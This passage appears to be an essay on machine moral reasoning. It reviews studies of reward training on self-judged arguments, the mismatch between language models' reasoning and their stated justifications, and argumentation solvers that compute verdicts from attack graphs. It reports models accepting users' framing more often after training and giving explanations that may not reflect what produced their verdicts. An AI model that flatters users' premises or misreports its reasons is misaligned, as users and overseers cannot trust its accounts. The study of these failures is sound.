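If good moral judgement depends on good arguments, then rewarding good arguments should improve a model's judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind with a small model from the Gemma 4 family. They paired each of 156 dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels with five ethical theories. For each pairing, the model wrote eight arguments, compared them two at a time in both orders, and was rewarded for writing the ones it judged better. The researchers then tested the model on material outside the training set.

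| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| verdict changes when the options appear in reverse order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| takes the narrator's side whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more consistent but no better at questioning what users told it. It also used "must" and "should" more often, which made it sound more decisive, and "because" and "even if" less often, which made its reasons and concessions less explicit.

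Suppose Hal tells a language model that nobody should have to pay for staying alive, and asks how to explain this to Carla. The model may write excellent arguments against payment that all assume this premise. It may also write the same arguments every time, so a consistency test would not reveal that the premise went unchallenged. Someone using Atkinson's critical questions would challenge the premise before helping Hal explain it to Carla.

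De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model, and each version only once. The fable test is also a rather indirect measure of moral judgement, since a reader can miss a fable's intended moral and still treat people well. But the rise in accepting the user's framing appeared again when a larger, unchanged model scored the same answers.

### Whether the stated arguments are the actual reasons

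An agent built by the Liverpool method can report the arguments from which it calculated its decision. A language model explains a verdict by generating more text, which may not describe what produced the verdict. The results on narration give reason to doubt such explanations, because if a model changes its verdict when only the point of view changes, the facts it cites cannot be the whole cause.

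*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons models gave before deciding with those they gave after, using 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups. A judge model sorted the reasons into those about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, and those about duties or fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable. The share of reasons about outcomes exceeded the share about duties or fairness by 5 percentage points on average when models reasoned first, and by 23 points when they decided first.

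The order of the task affected the models' decisions as well as their reasons. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models that reasoned first scored 0.79 and models that decided first scored 0.64. Because the two sets of reasons accompany partly different choices, the difference between them does not show that models decide on one basis and then invent another. Samway and colleagues found that reasons given beforehand corresponded more closely to the models' decisions, but they do not claim to have shown that the reasons caused the decisions.

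Henselmans and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they compare reasoning and justification for the same verdict. For each model, the justification used a different scheme from the reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and about 16% of the justifications. One model assigned all the schemes, so some of these differences may come from inconsistent labelling, but the shift towards outcomes matches the pattern in the self-driving car study. A person who reads only the justification may therefore think that rules or promises mattered less to the verdict than the model's reasoning suggests.

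The models also defended their reasoning better than their justifications. This comparison is less reliable, because the models could see both texts when defending their reasoning but only the justification when defending their justification. Outsiders often can't make the comparison. GPT-5.4's developer encrypts its reasoning, and the developers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro provide only summaries, which may be inaccurate.

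A user can test whether a model's stated reason was decisive without seeing any hidden reasoning. If a model advises Hal to leave the insulin because Carla is too poor to replace it, the user can tell the model that she has plenty of money. If the model then repeats its advice but gives a different objection, her poverty was probably not decisive.

### Leaving the conclusion to a solver

Another approach has a language model write the arguments and a solver, a program that applies exact rules, compute which to accept. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses Dung's attack graphs with a cautious rule called the *grounded extension*. Like Bench-Capon's EXTEND, the solver starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, then repeatedly adds any that the accepted arguments defend until there are none left to add.

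If the attacks form no cycle, the grounded rule gives the same result as a preferred extension. When two arguments attack each other and nothing else decides between them, the solver accepts neither. This would matter in q3, where Hal and Carla both have money. Applying the grounded rule to the attacks that succeed under equal treatment, a solver would accept that Hal should take the insulin, but it would accept neither his paying for a replacement nor Carla's buying one. A robot that acted only on grounded arguments would therefore have no reason to get Carla the insulin she needs to live, whereas preferred extensions at least show that either plan is acceptable.

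The solver's conclusion follows from the graph and the rule, and anyone can repeat the calculation. A persuasive style cannot make a defeated argument succeed. This improves on asking a language model directly for a verdict, but it covers only the last step, from the graph to the conclusion.

The solver cannot detect whether the graph is complete. If the language model omits the principle that nobody should save himself by endangering another, as Bench-Capon did in his second model, the verdict on payment can change even if the solver calculates correctly.

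The solver also cannot check whether the labels are right. In the pharmacist case, an audience that ranks life first rejects the argument for payment, which is labeled "property". A language model might label it "life" instead, which is also defensible because replacing the stock protects other patients. The argument for payment could then defeat the argument from necessity, and the audience would have two preferred extensions, one with payment and one without. Under the grounded rule, it would accept nothing.

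*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) shows how much the outcome can depend on the ranking. In a dispute between a bank and a customer who wants a refund, the ranking puts customer protection first, as courts typically do. The arguments that promote customer protection win, and the paper notes that one can see which party is preferred before considering all the arguments. If someone asks a language model for both the labels and the ranking, the model's answers therefore determine much of the outcome before the solver runs.

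De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a solver more narrowly, to check that their dilemmas were real conflicts. A language model described each situation and its two duties in logical form. The solver, Z3, then tested whether a person could fulfil either duty alone but not both together, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. If the duties are to keep Hal alive and to keep Carla alive, q0 would pass this test and the other three starting states would fail, because both people can survive in them. If the second duty is instead not to take Carla's insulin without permission, all four would pass. Z3 does not check whether the duties the language model wrote are the right ones for the story. The researchers also note that their encoding cannot express that one duty outweighs the other, a judgement that a value order is supposed to supply.

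The solver doesn't show that the graph contains the language model's actual reasons. The model could reach a verdict first and then write arguments and attacks that lead to it. It could also write its answer without using the solver's result. A designer can prevent this second problem by making the system act directly on the result. The accepted arguments then determine what the system does, but they don't explain why the model wrote those arguments and left out others.
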